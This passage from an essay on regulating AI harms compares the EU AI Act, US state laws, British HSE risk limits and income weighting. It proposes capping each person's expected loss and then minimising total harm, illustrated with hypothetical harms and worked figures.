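An assessment for Harm A would therefore have to identify the claimants as a group at risk. But the Act doesn't limit how much they may lose, so the office could describe the danger accurately and go ahead anyway, unless another law prevented it. The Act's outright bans are stricter. For example, nobody may use AI to exploit people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm, however much others would gain.

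The duties for high-risk uses, such as assessing benefits claims, were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amending law had delayed them until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, so some claimants could wait years for protection.

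Since January 1, 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Employers also may not use zip codes as a substitute for those characteristics. If a company's software shortlists 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants, that difference could be evidence of a violation even if the company has only a few hundred applicants.

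The company could equalize the two rates by levelling down to 18%, which would help nobody. The Illinois rule would not help the claimants in Harm A because it covers only employment. Poverty is not usually a protected characteristic, so broader discrimination laws might not help them either, unless the fault affected, for example, one race more than another.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act imposed wider duties, but a replacement based mainly on giving people notice became law in May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). At that point, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency,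 audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for organizations that use AI, so the Illinois employment rule would probably survive.

Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, suggested a similar division of labor at a debate (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to keep their authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety. The technology industry would prefer a single national standard. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an estimate by a trade group's economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. This total depends on the group's own assumptions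 and does not show who would lose protection.

### Separate limits for individuals and disasters

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous workplaces, uses two criteria that it describes in its guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The equity criterion entitles everyone to a certain level of protection, and the utility criterion compares the benefits of a safety measure with its cost.

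To protect individuals, HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for a worker. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

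Each limit covers dangers that the other does not. A plant that exposes two neighbors to a 1-in-2,000 risk breaks the individual limit, though it could never kill 50 people. Suppose another plant has a 1-in-4,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people at random in a town of 20,000. Each resident's risk is only 1 in 1.6 million, which is broadly acceptable, but the plant breaks the limit for large accidents. Keeney showed that making independent risks more equal makes multiple deaths more likely, so a regulator who limits individual risk has a good reason to limit disasters separately.

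The Netherlands has used a guideline for industrial sites that is stricter for larger accidents. An accident that kills ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred no more than once in 10 million years. The larger accident kills ten times as many people but has to be a hundred times less likely, so the guideline gives large accidents more weight than their expected deaths alone would.

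HSE's limits could support work on AI catastrophes, although HSE did not design them for AI. If AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next hundred years, as Ord estimates, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 a year. This is five times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. If the catastrophe would kill five billion of the world's roughly eight billion people, each person's risk is about 1 in 1,600 a year, around six times the limit for members of the public. Ord's estimate is a personal judgment, whereas an engineer can often base estimates for a chemical plant on past failures of similar valves and pipes. Still, someone who accepts his estimate can conclude that the risk is too high without counting future generations or even adding up harms to different people.

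Radiation protection also combines the two aims. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable and limiting how much any one person may receive. Its 2007 recommendations set the limit for members of the public at 1 millisievert a year from planned activities, not counting medical treatment. A nuclear plant may not expose a neighbor to more than this limit, even if doing so would lower the total dose to everyone else.

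### Weighting losses by income

Some governments have changed the total itself by giving more weight to money that poor people gain or lose. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, to let agencies use the weight

$$\left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{1.4}.$$

A dollar then counts as $2.64 (2^1.4) for someone with half the median income and as $0.38 for someone with twice the median. Suppose a regulation costs the richer person $100 and gives the poorer person $50. It fails an unweighted cost-benefit test by $50, but it passes with the weights because the benefit becomes $132 and the cost becomes $38.

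Weights like these could also affect whether a loss reaches a threshold such as California's $1 billion. If an AI system caused 100,000 households with half the median income to lose $5,000 each, the unweighted loss would be $500 million, but the weighted loss would be $1.32 billion, which is over the threshold.

On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revised circular and restore the 2003 version. The 2003 version calls for a separate description of how costs and benefits fall on different groups but provides no income weights. Britain's Treasury kept a method similar to the revoked one in the 2022 edition of its Green Book, with an exponent of 1.3 instead of 1.4. At that exponent, a dollar's worth of benefit counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median income.

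Even a utilitarian can support income weights, since a dollar usually matters more to a poor person. These weights would not change the ranking of Harms A, B and C, whose losses are already measured in welfare. A prioritarian would want a further weight.

### A cap on each person's loss, then the smallest total

We can adapt HSE's approach to AI by limiting what any person or group may have to bear, and then choosing the option with the smallest total harm within that limit. If $L_i(x)$ is person $i$'s expected loss under option $x$, and $c$ is the cap, the rule for individuals is

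$$\min_x \sum_i L_i(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_i(x)\le c\ \text{ for every person } i.$$

A cap on a group's average loss would work the same way, but it would have to be lower than the individual cap to make any difference. If nobody loses more than one unit, no group's average loss can be more than one unit.

In the hypothetical society, the budget can prevent only one harm, so people will bear the other two. The next table shows the harm that remains under each choice, ignoring the slight overlap between the harms.

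| Harm prevented | Remaining loss to each claimant | Remaining loss to each of the million | Total remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.095 | 95,080 |
| B | 10 | 0.045 | 85,000 |
| C | 10.02 | 0.05 | 90,080 |

With a cap of one unit, the society has to prevent A, because each claimant would otherwise lose about ten units. Preventing A leaves 10,080 more units of expected harm than preventing B would. If the budget covered two harms, the society would prevent A to satisfy the cap and then B, which has a larger total than C. A utilitarian would instead prevent B and C.

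Any cap from 0.1 to just under 10 puts A first, so the exact figure matters fairly little. The ranking also holds under some uncertainty about the catastrophe. With a cap of one, A stays first until the probability of B rises above about 1 in 52. But just below that point, the rule still puts the claimants first even though B's expected harm is more than 20 times A's. Few people who care about totals at all would accept so large a sacrifice. An official could avoid it by relaxing the cap when the stakes elsewhere are high enough, but the cap would then protect the claimants less reliably.

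### Who sets the cap

Whoever sets the cap also has to decide what it measures, and that choice can reverse the ranking. In the original version of Harm A, claimants lose half their welfare but nobody dies, so A stays within HSE's limits on deaths. If B's 1-in-1,000 chance applies to a single year, B exceeds the individual limit for the public tenfold and the limit for large accidents fivefold, so an official using these limits would prevent B first. In the version where 40 of the 4,000 claimants die, each claimant's risk of death is 1 in 100, and A exceeds the individual limit by much more than B does.

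The official could also set a minimum level of welfare. A minimum of 15 would protect the claimants, who would otherwise drop from 20 to 10, but not comfortable people who drop from 50 to 40. A cap on the size of each person's loss would protect both groups equally. The choice depends on whether the aim is to help the badly off or to prevent large losses to anyone.

These are value judgments, so a legislature has a better claim to make them than a company or a panel of experts. But legislators' numbers can be rather arbitrary. The version of SB 53 analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the enacted law lowered it to more than 50. Majorities also have little reason to protect small groups, so those groups would probably need a constitutional right or a court to secure a cap.

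AI companies largely set their own limits. OpenAI says in its framework that it will halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said its coming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and that the company was rewriting the framework. A limit gives people little protection if the company it restricts can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient, though experience with new models may be a good reason to revise a safety policy.

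State laws partly address this problem by making it harder for a company to break or quietly weaken its limits, though it can still choose weak ones at the start. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a company's first failure to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one.

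### When every option breaks the cap

Sometimes no option satisfies the cap. Suppose the cap is one unit and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the society prevents A, each of the million people has an expected loss of about five units. If it prevents B, each claimant loses ten.

One response is to minimize the largest individual loss. The society would then repair the benefits system and leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, which is very hard to accept. Another is to add up the amounts by which people's losses exceed the cap. Preventing A leaves about 4.05 million units of excess loss, and preventing B leaves 36,000, so the society should prevent B. This answer is more sensible, but it depends on adding up different people's losses, which the cap was supposed to limit.

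HSE's approach offers a third response, which is to require a company whose plant exceeds the limit to reduce the risk or, normally, stop the activity if it can't. The regulator then does not have to pick the least bad way of running the plant. The benefits office could switch off its software and return to checking claims by hand. If AI development is causing the risk in B, the government could halt it until the danger falls below the limit. Neither measure would necessarily use much of the budget, though halting AI development would delay its benefits and might require agreement with other countries. For a natural pandemic, there may be no activity to stop, so the society has to spend more or accept that someone will bear too much risk.

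### Tiny risks to everyone

The cap does not apply to tiny losses, but they still count toward the total. If each of eight billion people has a 1-in-a-million chance of dying every year, the risk to each person is at the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000 a year, and the second part of the rule counts all of them. This is an advantage over Curran's view, which would disregard such small risks whenever they competed with saving someone from certain death.

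For the same reason, the rule will not satisfy everyone who objects to aggregation. Suppose the benefits fault took 0.9 units from each claimant, just below a cap of one. The claimants would lose 3,600 units in total, compared with 45,000 from the nuisance in Harm C. The rule would therefore give priority to preventing the nuisance, even though each claimant would lose 20 times as much as anyone affected by it.

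Small risks from separate AI systems can also add up. If each of a thousand systems exposed the public to an independent 1-in-a-million annual risk of death, no single system would seem dangerous, but together they would create an annual risk of about 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's limit for the public. The state laws have a similar gap because they count only the damage from a single incident.

The period that a cap covers matters too. An annual cap of one unit would allow claimants to fall from 20 units to 10 over ten years. To prevent this, an official would have to cap claimants' total losses from all systems over the whole period. That would require sensitive records linking different agencies' decisions to the same people.
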